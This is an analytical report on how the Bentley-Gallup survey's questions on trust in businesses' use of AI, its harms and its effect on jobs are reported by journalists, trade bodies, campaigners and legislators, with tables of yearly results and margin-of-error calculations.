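# How the Bentley-Gallup survey findings on AI are cited in media and policy debates

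## What does the Bentley-Gallup survey ask about AI, and what has it found?

The Bentley-Gallup Business in Society survey is a yearly poll of what U.S. adults think of business. Bentley University, a business-focused university in Massachusetts, runs it with the polling company Gallup. It began in 2022, and since 2023 Gallup has also asked respondents about artificial intelligence (AI), including whether they trust businesses to use it responsibly and whether it does more harm than good. Most of the answers are unfavourable to AI, and they are now cited in news stories and debates over AI regulation.

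The Bentley-Gallup survey has always been aimed at executives, and its purpose was not to inform regulation. In its first year, it polled 5,757 adults under the name "Force for Good". Bentley's president, E. LaBrent Chrite, opens Bentley-Gallup (2025) by asking how a company can sell to customers who are "so clearly unsettled and divided". AI takes up six of that report's 37 pages, between a chapter on whether companies should speak out about current events and one on tariffs and buying American. On the web page for Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2023* (2023), one of the six highlighted findings was about AI, while the others covered topics such as the four-day week and the price of healthcare. For Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), two of the six were about AI, including one on AI-made advertisements. Gallup lists 20 articles drawn from the survey,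 and five are about AI.

This background explains some of the choices in the questionnaire. For instance, when Gallup asked in 2024 what would most reduce people's concerns about AI, it offered a list of actions businesses could take. The most popular answer, at 57%, was for companies to be transparent about how they use AI (Bentley-Gallup, 2024).

### The three questions

The trust question reads: "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Respondents can answer "a lot," "some," "not much" or "not at all." The question doesn't define "responsibly" or name a company, so one person may think of a chatbot developer and another of a supermarket that screens job applications by computer.

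Respondents say whether they trust companies to use AI responsibly "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". When Bentley announced in 2023 that 79% of Americans don't trust companies to do this, it was adding the 41% who said "not much" to the 38% who said "not at all". The following year's 77% combined 44% and 33% for the same two answers. Pollsters often combine answers like this, and the favourable figure likewise adds "some" to "a lot". But a reader who takes the 79% to mean no trust at all roughly doubles the share of people who gave that answer.

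The survey asks respondents whether, in their opinion, artificial intelligence does more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. At least half have chosen "equal amounts" every year. Someone citing the 2026 results could therefore accurately say that only 9% think AI does more good than harm, or that 61% stop short of saying it does more harm than good. Bentley and Gallup's own 2025 report has a loosely worded heading, "Americans continue to see AI as doing more harm than good", although 57% had answered "equal amounts". The heading is true only of the respondents who took a side, since 31% of the full sample said more harm and 12% said more good.

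Gallup also asks whether AI will raise, lower or leave unchanged the country's total number of jobs over the coming decade. In 2023, 75% of respondents expected a decrease, 6% an increase and 19% no effect, according to Bentley-Gallup (2023).

The answers to the three questions tend to go together. In 2024, 55% of those who saw more harm than good in AI had no trust at all in businesses to use it responsibly, compared with 16% of those who saw more good than harm. But majorities of both groups, 88% and 59% respectively, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Some people evidently expect job losses and still view AI favourably, so it would be a mistake to count everyone who expects them as an opponent of AI.

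### How Gallup collects the answers

Gallup runs the survey on the web with members of its Gallup Panel, a standing group of respondents. The panel is probability-based, which means Gallup recruits members at random, by dialling landline and mobile numbers and sampling postal addresses, and people cannot volunteer. Gallup then weights the answers using population figures from the government's Current Population Survey, so that groups underrepresented in the sample count for more.

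The cheaper alternative is an opt-in panel, whose members signed up themselves. The pollster again weights their answers to resemble the population. YouGov, whose polls on AI are widely quoted, picked respondents for *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) from its opt-in panel and weighted them by gender, age, race, education and region, among other things. Weighting can correct the mix of ages or degrees, but it is less able to correct for whatever makes someone join a survey panel.

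Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, left opt-in polls out of a comparison of AI surveys for this reason. His example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked the same question in its own probability-based panel, 3% agreed. This is an extreme case, because careless or joking answers inflate a rare opinion far more than a common one, so it doesn't imply errors of 17 points on an ordinary question about AI. It does justify trusting the Bentley-Gallup survey somewhat more because of how it recruits respondents.

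Random recruitment also makes it meaningful to report a margin of sampling error, the range within which a result would fall 95 times in 100 if only the chance selection of respondents varied. The maximum margin in 2025 was 2.8 percentage points, so if 31% of respondents trusted businesses that year, the true figure was probably between about 28 and 34%. A simple random sample of 3,007 people would have had a margin of about 1.8 points. The survey's margin is larger because its results are weighted, and counting some people's answers more than others' makes the results less precise, as if the sample were smaller. The margin covers only chance error, and Bentley and Gallup warn in their notes that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce more.

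*Bentley University* (2026), Gallup's web page for the joint research, lists a sample of 3,270 adults surveyed from May 4 to 11, 2026. If Gallup weighted that sample much as it did the year before, the maximum margin of error should be about 2.7 percentage points.

### Four years of answers

The table combines the Bentley-Gallup results for 2023 to 2025 with those in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

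| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| Trust businesses "not at all" | 38% | 33% | 28% | – |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Equal amounts of harm and good | 50% | 56% | 57% | 52% |
| More good than harm | 10% | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| AI will reduce the number of U.S. jobs | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
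| Adults surveyed | 5,458 | 5,835 | 3,007 | 3,270 |
| Dates | May 8–15 | April 29–May 6 | May 5–12 | May 4–11 |
| Maximum margin (points) | ±1.8 | ±2.1 | ±2.8 | about ±2.7 (estimate) |

The text of Gallup's 2026 article breaks out "not at all" only for adults under 30, hence the gap in the second row.

Gallup describes the period to 2025 as two years of improving attitudes. That is right overall, but answers to the two main questions improved in different years. The share seeing more harm than good fell nine points in 2024 and then did not change. Trust rose only from 21% to 23% in 2024, which could easily be chance, and then rose eight points in 2025. Distrust did become less severe in 2024, as "not at all" fell five points and "not much" rose three. Over the two years, "not much" ended where it had started, at 41%, so the ten-point gain in trust matches a ten-point fall in "not at all".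 Individual people needn't have moved directly from "not at all" to trust, since many may have moved up a single step.

In the 2026 survey, the figure for the trust question fell from 31% to 27%. Comparing two years means allowing for chance in both samples, which widens the margin of error for this question to roughly 3.5 points, treating the samples as independent. The fall is just larger than that, but Gallup rounds its published figures, so the real drop in the sample could be nearer three points than four. Gallup's description, "not a large decline", seems about right. The rises on the harm question (eight points) and the jobs question (six points) are well outside what chance would produce.

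Opinion also worsened unevenly. Views on harm are nearly back to their 2023 level, while trust lost four of the ten points it had gained. Only views on jobs were more negative in 2026 than in any of the other three years, so describing the latest survey as a record low for AI across the board overstates the findings.

Bentley and Gallup suggested in their 2023 release that people might distrust AI because they didn't know much about it, but the later surveys offer little support for this. The share of adults who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who saw more harm than good rose by eight points. In the 2024 sample, people who claimed more knowledge tended to worry less. But even among those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, 31% saw more harm than good and 22% saw more good than harm, and nearly seven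 in ten had little or no trust in businesses when it came to AI. Self-rated knowledge is a weak measure, so these results don't rule out lack of knowledge as a cause of distrust.

Respondents rated AI as more capable in 2026 than in 2023, so a belief that it works badly doesn't seem to be why people are growing more negative about it either. Over those three years, the share saying that AI does worse than a person fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the movement was to "about as well", with little to "better".

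### Young adults and Republicans in 2026

Much of the 2026 shift against AI comes from adults under 30. The share of them who say AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the largest increase of any age group. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share answering "not at all" rose from 29% to 41%. 75% now expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs, up from 62%, and the share expecting it to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

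This is a reversal over four years. In 2023, only 30% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, ten points below the figure for all adults, and those aged 45 to 59 were the most negative, at 47%. The share among under-30s fell to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025. The national figure stayed at 31% in 2025, so older adults must have become slightly less negative as young adults became more so. Young adults therefore began to sour on AI a year before Gallup's headline about Americans cooling toward it.

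Survey results for subgroups are less reliable than those for the whole sample because the margin of error widens as the group shrinks. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership of the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC, the margin was 2.9 points for the whole sample, 4.7 for the 669 Republicans and 6.6 for the 405 people who were independents or gave no party. If Bentley-Gallup's under-30 group has a margin as wide as 6.6 points, a year-on-year change needs to reach about nine points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The changes among young people on harm, trust and jobs are all bigger than that. But the same people answered all three questions, so the results don't independently confirm each other, and one unusual sample of young respondents would shift them all. Gallup also found the same drift in other research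 on Gen Z, done with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, which supports these results.

Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems at Bentley, suggests a cause on Bentley University's page: students and young professionals fear companies will replace people with AI, and they also care more about the energy and water that data centres consume. The fear of replacement fits the jump on the jobs question. But under-30s are still less likely to expect job losses than people aged 45 to 59, among whom the figure rose from 75% to 84%. If fear for jobs drives the young, it would have to be fear for their own careers, which the jobs question doesn't measure because it is about the national total.

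Bentley's headline figure for young people is that 79% of them don't trust businesses to use AI. This figure is easy to confuse with two others when quoting the survey from memory, because 79% of all adults distrusted businesses on AI in 2023, and in 2026, 79% of all adults expect AI to reduce jobs.

Republicans remain the political group with the most trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust fell from 41% to 35%, the largest drop Gallup reported for any party group. If the margin of error is similar to AP-NORC's for Republicans, a six-point change from one year to the next would be just within the range expected by chance, so the drop is only weak evidence of a real decline. Republicans' higher level of trust is less surprising, given that 57% of them trusted businesses in general to act in society's interest in 2025, compared with 39% of Democrats.

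## How have journalists reported the figures, and do the reports match the data?

Most press reports of the Bentley-Gallup survey get the percentages right. When journalists make errors, they tend to misinterpret neutral answers, give the wrong year for a figure, or wrongly explain why opinion changed. Some of the least precise wording came from Gallup and Bentley themselves.

### Coverage from 2023 to 2026

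Coverage in 2023 focused on distrust. Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll* reported that four in five adults didn't trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Its subheading used the phrase "widespread distrust", which came from Noah Giansiracusa, a Bentley mathematician. He told the site he was surprised that tech critics' worries had reached the mainstream. Tech.co, a technology site, put the 79% in its headline and explained in the text that the figure combined the answers "not much" and "not at all". SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, wrote that many people were sceptical about employers using AI responsibly. But Gallup had asked about businesses, and many respondents may have answered as customers rather than employees.

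Tech.co also predicted that a shift in public perception was "likely on the horizon", because adults under 30 were more optimistic than older adults about what AI could do. By 2026, adults under 30 were the age group least likely to trust businesses with AI.

Americans' opinion of AI improved in 2024, but the coverage tended to emphasize their concerns. Gallup titled its article "Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence". Auto Remarketing, a trade publication for car dealers, wrote that consumers "appear to be getting more cautious". Answers to the three main questions don't support that. The share who thought AI does more harm than good had fallen nine points, trust had risen two points, and expectations of job losses hadn't changed. HR Dive, a news site on human resources, called Americans "still hesitant" but reported the nine-point fall.

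Trust then rose eight points in 2025, but reports of the rise from outside Bentley and Gallup are hard to find. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Businesses Trust of AI Ticks Up Slightly* (2025) is one exception, a two-sentence notice. Its title reverses the relationship, since the public's trust in businesses rose. Bentley didn't promote the finding much either. It gave the rise a web page, but its news story on that year's survey (Bentley University, 2025) opened with business as a force for good and the promotion of U.S.-made goods.

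The survey got far more coverage in 2026. The press list for Bentley University's *Business in Society Report* has 30 entries from February 2026 onwards, and 16 of them use that year's AI results. Five of the 16 are about AI-made advertisements and the other 11 are about attitudes to AI more generally, in outlets including Wired, Forbes, Semafor and The Hill. AI was a bigger political story by then, and Gallup had published a separate article on AI in advertising, which gave reporters more to write about. The increase may also reflect a preference for bad news among journalists.

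Many of the 2026 mentions are background in stories about something else. According to Bentley University, TheStreet used the 27% trust figure in a story about AI executives signing a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, and Fortune used the jobs figure in a story about unrest in France. A passing mention usually has room for only one number, so it is hard to convey a question with three possible answers.

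### What happens to the neutral half

Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens by stating that U.S. adults "see more harm than good from the use of AI", but a few lines later it reports that 56% see equal amounts of each. Like the heading in the 2025 report, the opening is true only of respondents who chose one or the other, though most readers would take it to describe a majority. Auto Remarketing repeated the opening almost word for word under a graphic from Bentley and Gallup.

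HR Dive included the neutral respondents but counted them as hesitant, along with those who saw more harm than good, to reach a figure of 87%. Counting them with the favourable respondents instead would allow a report that 69% of Americans have no great problem with AI. Answers to the harm question don't show which description fits the neutral respondents better.

In the same survey, 77% had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Only 44% took a side on the harm question, so even if all of them distrusted businesses, at least 33 points must come from the 56% who were neutral. This means at least 59% of the neutral respondents distrusted businesses on AI. "Hesitant about businesses using AI" therefore fairly describes most of them, although HR Dive's method of adding the two answers together doesn't establish it.

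Tech Brew wrote in 2023 that 50% "were split on the question", which could suggest that they disagreed with each other, but they all gave the same answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Tech.co reported all three answers properly but had a similar problem elsewhere in its article. Under a heading about tasks where people trust AI to outperform humans, it gave 68% for customising online content, 65% for recommending products and 60% for helping with homework. Tech Brew reported that 38%, 27% and 26% respectively thought AI would do these tasks *better* than a human. Tech.co's figures must also include everyone who thought AI would do about as well.

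The news reports on the 2026 survey were more careful. The Hill's headline, "More now say AI does more harm than good", describes a change and doesn't imply a majority. Semafor wrote that "nearly four in 10" saw more harm, which makes clear that this is a minority view, but it left out the 52% in the middle. A Forbes article was less careful, at least as Bentley describes it. The article used the 9% who see more good than harm as evidence of an "AI trust gap", although Gallup measured trust separately, at 27%.

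### Does learning about AI make people dislike it?

In *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, a piece for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) cited two of the 2026 results together. More adults called themselves knowledgeable about AI than in 2024, and more saw it as harmful than in 2025. Wilkins inferred that people seem to want AI less as they learn more about it, but the headline omits the "seem".

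Two years earlier, Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, had suggested the opposite, linking Americans' growing familiarity with AI to their decreasing concern about its harmfulness (Bentley University, 2024). When trust rose in 2025, Mareike Möhlmann, who teaches information systems at Bentley, similarly said in Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* that exposure and use "seem to be fostering greater trust". Familiarity with a new technology nearly always grows, so commentators can link it to any change in opinion that year.

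The conclusion also depends on which survey question a journalist cites. Between 2024 and 2026, the period covered by the survey's familiarity figures, the share of respondents who saw AI as doing more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, but trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose, from 23% to 27%. Someone who looked only at the trust question could have written the opposite of Futurism's headline.

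Growth in the share of adults who call themselves knowledgeable about AI can explain at most three points of the eight-point rise in perceived harm between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 64% of adults called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable, and 31% of all adults saw more harm than good. In the case most favourable to Wilkins, everyone who saw more harm was in the knowledgeable group, which means 48% of that group did. If the knowledgeable share then rose to 70%, as it did by 2026, and each group's views stayed the same, the national figure would rise to 34%. Gallup found 39%, so at least five points must come from opinion changing within the groups. People who already called themselves knowledgeable may have learned more and liked AI less as a result, but the two trends don't show that this happened.

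The real 2024 data also support Wilkins less than this imagined case does. People who claimed more knowledge tended to worry less, so a more knowledgeable public should, if anything, have been slightly less negative.

Bentley's release that year nevertheless highlighted that, among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI, those who saw more harm than good outnumbered those who saw more good than harm. This group was no more likely than other adults to see more harm than good, but it was more likely to see more good than harm (22%, against 13% of all adults) and less likely to be neutral. It made up only 9% of adults, or roughly 525 respondents. If weighting affected the group's answers about as much as the full sample's, the margin of error on its nine-point gap between harm and good is around ten points, so the gap could be due to chance.

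People who know more about AI are hard to compare with people who know less because the two groups also differ in other ways. In 2024, 72% of men and 57% of women said they were at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, and the share dropped sharply among people aged 60 and over. If men like AI more for some unrelated reason, knowledge will appear to make people more favourable. People who already like AI may also go on to read about it. To find out how learning about AI changes people's views, Gallup would have to follow the same people as they learn, or give information about AI to a randomly chosen half of a sample and compare the two halves. It should be able to do the first with any members of its standing panel who answered in more than one year.

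### Four results of 79%, and a misplaced 31%

To the three easily confused results of 79%, Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) added a fourth.

| Year | Group | What 79% of them answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All adults | They trust businesses "not much" or "not at all" to use AI responsibly |
| 2026 | Adults aged 18–29 | They trust businesses "not much" or "not at all" to use AI responsibly |
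| 2026 | All adults | AI will reduce the number of U.S. jobs over 10 years |
| 2026 | All adults | They saw advertisements in the past 30 days that looked AI-made |

The 79% figure is the one most likely to mislead, because it is out of date and still circulates. In February 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that "79% of Americans don't trust companies to use AI responsibly" without dating the figure. It was nearly three years old, and the latest figure was 69%. The general point holds, since most Americans still distrusted businesses on AI, but Axios listed the figure as evidence of "rising concern" when distrust had fallen in both later surveys. The wording closely matches Bentley's 2023 headline, so it may have come from an old page. Bentley University includes the Axios article in its press list without mentioning the figure's age.

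Anyone citing distrust among all adults today should use 73%, the share left after the 27% who trust businesses "a lot" or "some".

Another error misrepresents the trend. *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops as concern over job losses* (2026), published by the Turkish news site Harici, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose to 39% from "31% recorded in 2023". The 2023 figure was 40%. Bentley's summary of The Hill's report contains the same mistake, which may or may not have been in the original. The share fell from 40% to 31% before rising to 39%, so Americans ended up almost as negative as they were in 2023. The wrong date makes it look as if they have only become more negative since then.

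Harici also reported that 31% of respondents don't trust companies at all, and that this is not a significant drop from 2023. The 2023 figure was 38%, so the drop would be significant if the 31% were right. Harici may have mistaken the 31% who did trust businesses in 2025 for the share who didn't trust them at all.

### Which yearly changes are larger than chance?

The margin of error for a change between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Each survey's margin varies with the percentage reported. Bentley-Gallup (2025) gives ±2.8 points for results near 50% and ±1.7 for results near 10% or 90%. For that year's 31% trust figure, the margin works out to about ±2.6.

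Using the estimated maximum margin of error of ±2.7 points for 2026, the margin for Gallup's 27% trust figure is about ±2.4 points. Combining this with the ±2.6-point margin for the 2025 figure gives √(2.6² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.5, so trust had to change by more than about 3.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If the maximum margin was the same in 2026 as in 2025, the threshold would be 3.6 points.

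The table applies the same method to the other changes.

| Change | Size (points) | Needed to exceed chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, 2023 to 2024 | +2 | 2.3 |
| Trust, 2024 to 2025 | +8 | 3.1 |
| Trust, 2025 to 2026 | −4 | 3.5 |
| More harm than good, 2023 to 2024 | −9 | 2.6 |
| More harm than good, 2025 to 2026 | +8 | 3.7 |
| AI will reduce jobs, 2025 to 2026 | +6 | 3.3 |

If opinion hadn't changed, a difference as large as the 2026 fall in trust would appear in about one in 38 pairs of surveys. Because of rounding, the actual drop in the sample could be anywhere from three to five points. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least three points about one time in ten, and of at least five points about one time in 180.

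Harici based its headline on the fall in trust, the least certain of the year's three main changes. It also described this as a fall in trust in AI, although Gallup had asked about trust in businesses. The rises in perceived harm and expected job losses were a much safer basis for a headline, as was the 2025 rise in trust, which was twice the size of the 2026 fall and attracted almost no attention.

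The share of young adults who see more harm than good in AI fell three points in 2024. A change that small in a group that size could be due to chance, so Gallup reasonably called their views "mostly unchanged".

Semafor reported that "nearly half" of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, which fairly describes the 47% in the 2026 survey. Bentley and Gallup's methodology notes give no margins of error for age groups, but if adults under 30 made up about a fifth of the sample, the margin for that group would be around ±6 points. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 53%, so the survey can't show whether most young Americans hold this view.

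## How have campaigners, trade bodies and legislators used the survey?

Trade bodies have cited the Bentley-Gallup survey, mainly to advise companies on how to win trust. Campaigners and legislators who want AI regulated have tended to use other polls, some also by Gallup.

A limited search of congressional testimony, bill analyses, agency comments and AI policy newsletters found no direct citation of the survey. It could have overlooked some, because citations often appear in the footnotes of long documents, where search engines can miss them, and a writer who uses the survey may credit only "Gallup".

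### What trade bodies took from the survey

*Americans are skeptical that AI will be used responsibly* (Price, 2023) summarised that year's results for Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers. Price reported that 79% of respondents had "limited to no trust" in businesses on AI. Price concluded that publishers should be transparent about AI, use it responsibly and keep explaining its benefits, but did not mention regulation.

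Price reported all three answers to the harm question for the public as a whole, but combined two of them when comparing racial groups. By that combined measure, 70% of Asian adults and 67% of Black adults said AI does more good than harm or equal amounts of both, compared with 60% of Hispanic adults and 59% of white adults. Price described Asian and Black adults as more positive about AI. HR Dive later added the "equal amounts" answer to the unfavourable one and called the combined group hesitant.

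Price also named fear of job losses as a key reason for the distrust, but the later surveys make this doubtful. Trust rose ten points between 2023 and 2025, while the share expecting AI to reduce jobs fell only two points, so most of the rise in trust probably had some other cause.

Bentley University discussed the 2023 results with executives at a dinner it hosted with the Massachusetts Business Roundtable, an association of large employers. The guests came from 11 organisations, including Comcast, Deloitte, Raytheon and Verizon. According to Bentley, the guests saw an opportunity to build trust with employees and customers, partly by talking about the ethics of AI.

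The Ohio Manufacturers' Association presented the 2025 results more positively, telling members in a notice that the data suggested "growing public confidence in the private sector", especially compared with trust in government. The share of respondents who trusted businesses on AI had risen to 31%, but 69% still had little or no trust, and the notice included neither figure.

Americans trust businesses more than the federal government to act in society's interest, but they distrust businesses' use of AI about as much as they distrust the government. Bentley University reports on its 2026 page that 69% of Americans in 2025 didn't trust the federal government to act in society's interest, and the same share didn't trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026 the figures were 74% and 73%. That year, 41% trusted businesses to act in society's interest, according to Gallup (2026).

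### Would transparency reassure people?

In 2024, Bentley University presented transparency as a remedy for public distrust of how businesses use AI. Its *Americans don’t trust the way businesses use AI*, whose full headline ends with "yet", reports that 77% don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but 57% would be less concerned if businesses were transparent about it. On the same page, Marabelli predicts that customers will be loyal to open companies. In 2025, Bentley placed a video on why transparency matters beside the news that more Americans trusted businesses with AI.

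The 57% is weaker evidence for this advice than it looks. Every option Gallup offered was an action by businesses, so the result can't show whether a law or an outside inspector would reassure people more. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions, and some might like a company less once they learned how it used AI. In 2026, 49% had a negative view of companies using AI to create advertisements and only 19% had a positive one, so labelling AI-made advertisements could put off many customers.

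Bentley and Gallup's advice also conflicts with another popular remedy, educating the public. Their 2024 press release, quoted by HR Dive, suggested that transparency "rather than offering education" might do more to help businesses win people over. Several senators have proposed public education on AI. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Enhance Consumer Literacy* describes a bill for a national AI literacy strategy and media campaign. IBM and BSA, a software trade body, endorsed the bill, and BSA argued that literacy and trust would spur AI adoption. A related bill led by Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz would have the Commerce Department run a public awareness campaign. Kelly's office publicized that bill in a release titled *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*.

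Neither release cites a poll. The Bentley-Gallup trend offers the senators little support, because perceived harm rose along with self-rated knowledge between 2024 and 2026. But both bills have aims besides raising trust, such as helping people avoid scams and recognise AI-generated media, and they could achieve those even if public opinion of AI did not improve.

### Public Citizen's polling memo

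In April 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen collected polls to persuade lawmakers that voters want AI regulated. Its list, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), has 24 entries and doesn't include the Bentley-Gallup survey. Public Citizen describes the evidence as "dozens of polls conducted over the past decade", though the oldest entry dates from December 2021. Five entries are polls by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. These are commissioned polls, meaning that an organisation that may have a position on the issue chose and paid for the questions.

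The first entry is a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit concerned with America's technological competitiveness. Public Citizen highlights that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations, and that 80% want the government to maintain rules even if AI develops more slowly. SCSP wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, so it had no obvious reason to slant the questions towards regulation.

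Many of the 97% who want rules for AI did not choose the government to write them. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that only 54% thought the U.S. government should create the rules for private AI companies, while 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules and 16% would let each company write its own. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, since these figures add up to more than 100%. At least 43% therefore wanted rules but didn't choose the government. Public Citizen puts the 97% under a heading saying that the public agrees "AI Must be Regulated", but leaves out this split.

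The 80% is better evidence of support for government action, because the question was about government rules and mentioned a trade-off. Only 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. But Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules without specifying which ones, so someone satisfied with existing law could have given the same answer as someone who wanted a new regulator. Public Citizen also omits that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. That finding is in tension with the group's opening claim that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment".

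Public Citizen probably left out Bentley-Gallup partly because the survey's trust and harm questions name no policy. Someone can distrust businesses on AI and still prefer industry standards, or no new rules at all, so the answers don't directly support the memo's call for a crackdown. However, at least four of the memo's entries contain no policy question either. Another entry includes a Pew Research Center finding that 59% of the public have little or no confidence that American companies will handle AI responsibly, although Bentley-Gallup's latest equivalent figure was higher, at 69%.

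Timing may partly explain why Public Citizen didn't cite the survey. Gallup didn't begin its 2026 survey until May, so the newest Bentley-Gallup results available to Public Citizen were from 2025. They showed two years of rising trust, and only 31% of respondents said that AI does more harm than good. Those results contradict Public Citizen's argument that opinion had turned "even more sharply" against AI in the last few years. It's also possible that Public Citizen didn't know about a survey aimed at executives.

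Public Citizen's memo also cites a Quinnipiac poll from April 2025 in which 73% said businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. The memo puts this finding under a heading about the need for more regulation. Bentley, by contrast, treats the same complaint as a reason for companies to disclose more voluntarily. Neither organisation's figure measures whether the public would prefer regulation or voluntary disclosure.

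### Several studies called "Gallup"

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, cited the SCSP survey in October 2025 while opposing a bill by Senator Ted Cruz, which the group said would let AI companies bypass federal safety rules. The group's *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) attributes the 80% figure only to "Gallup". A reader who knew Gallup's work with Bentley could easily assume the figure came from that work.

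Demand Progress's release mainly promotes its own online poll of 1,700 registered voters, and adds findings from Pew and the Institute for Family Studies. In the poll, 57% wanted *more* government oversight of AI companies even if it slowed progress, 23 points below Gallup's result for maintaining rules. The difference in wording may explain part of the gap, because people who are happy with current rules would have had reason to support maintaining them but not adding oversight. The two polls also sampled different groups, so wording may not explain all of it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, and urge particular caution when people use them for strategy and decisions.

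Republican staff cited a different Gallup study in a memo for a June 2025 House hearing on AI in communications and technology. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2025) opens its background section by stating that nearly every American uses some form of AI each week, sometimes without knowing it. Its first footnote cites a January 2025 Gallup article, "Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It". The staff used the article to show how widespread AI is, before discussing its uses in telephone networks and the infrastructure it needs. They included nothing on whether people trust AI. The Young-Schatz bill addresses the same lack of awareness with a campaign that would inform people how prevalent AI is in their daily lives.

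The table lists separately the Gallup studies that these groups used. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts cites the last one, a study of Gen Z, in his office's *AI Accountability Agenda*, using a New York Times report as the source.

| Gallup study | Finding used | Who used it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Business in Society, with Bentley | 79% distrust businesses on AI (2023); trust rising (2025) | Price and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, to inform companies |
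| AI survey with SCSP, 2025 | 97% want rules; 80% want them even if AI slows | Public Citizen and Demand Progress, to argue for regulation |
| Everyday products, January 2025 | People use AI without realising it | House Energy and Commerce Committee staff, as background to a hearing |
| Gen Z study, 2026 | 18% of young people feel hopeful about AI | Office of Senator Markey, to argue for regulation |

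The confusion can also make the Bentley-Gallup survey hard to find. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the research group kept updating until January 2024, has an entry for "Gallup (Sep 13, 2023)" with 5,458 responses. The sample size identifies it as that year's Bentley-Gallup survey, but the entry doesn't mention Bentley or give any results. The lack of results probably wasn't a judgement on the survey, because the entries after it have none either.

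Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Brookings Institution, in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. That was fair in April 2025, when Bentley and Gallup had asked their AI questions in only two surveys. They have now asked them in four, enough to show a reversal in opinion, but the survey is about business and includes too few questions on AI to be a comprehensive tracker.

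### From opinion to legislation

Markey's agenda is a package of bills on subjects from workplace surveillance to data centres. Besides the Gen Z figure, his introduction cites Pew, NBC News and YouGov findings that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, 57% of voters think its risks outweigh its benefits, and 71% of Americans think it is advancing too quickly. Markey concludes that Congress "must regulate AI now". None of the four figures is about regulation, so legislators sometimes use polls to support policies that the polls didn't cover. The Bentley-Gallup trust question would have supported Markey's argument equally well.

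Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made a similar choice in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an April 2026 opinion piece calling for a moratorium on new data centres. He opened with a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% thought AI would do more harm than good. The latest Bentley-Gallup figure was 31%, with 57% expecting equal amounts of harm and good, which would have made a much weaker opening. He also cited Quinnipiac's finding that 74% think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI, which supports his case for legislation more directly.

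Sanders later cited Gallup's work with SCSP. The cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto reports in *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* that he used the 97% figure in a post on X urging Congress to act. The site's headline presents agreement that AI safety should have rules as a demand for regulation, and leaves out the 43% who wanted rules but didn't choose the government to write them.

In Massachusetts, Bentley's home state, supporters of a bill had a poll that asked directly about the bill's subject. MassINC, a local research organisation, asked voters about a proposal to make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the attorney general, with penalties for those that didn't comply. According to Agency Checklists (2026), 75% supported it. MassINC scheduled its presentation for July 20, four days after Democrats in the state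 senate released their plans for regulating AI. Its pollster, Steve Koczela, said the findings meant the senate's bill was popular with voters.

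## How does the survey compare with other polls, and what can one question show?

Like Bentley and Gallup, other pollsters find that more Americans view AI negatively than positively. Their results differ on the size of the gap and how it has changed since 2023, largely because they ask different questions.

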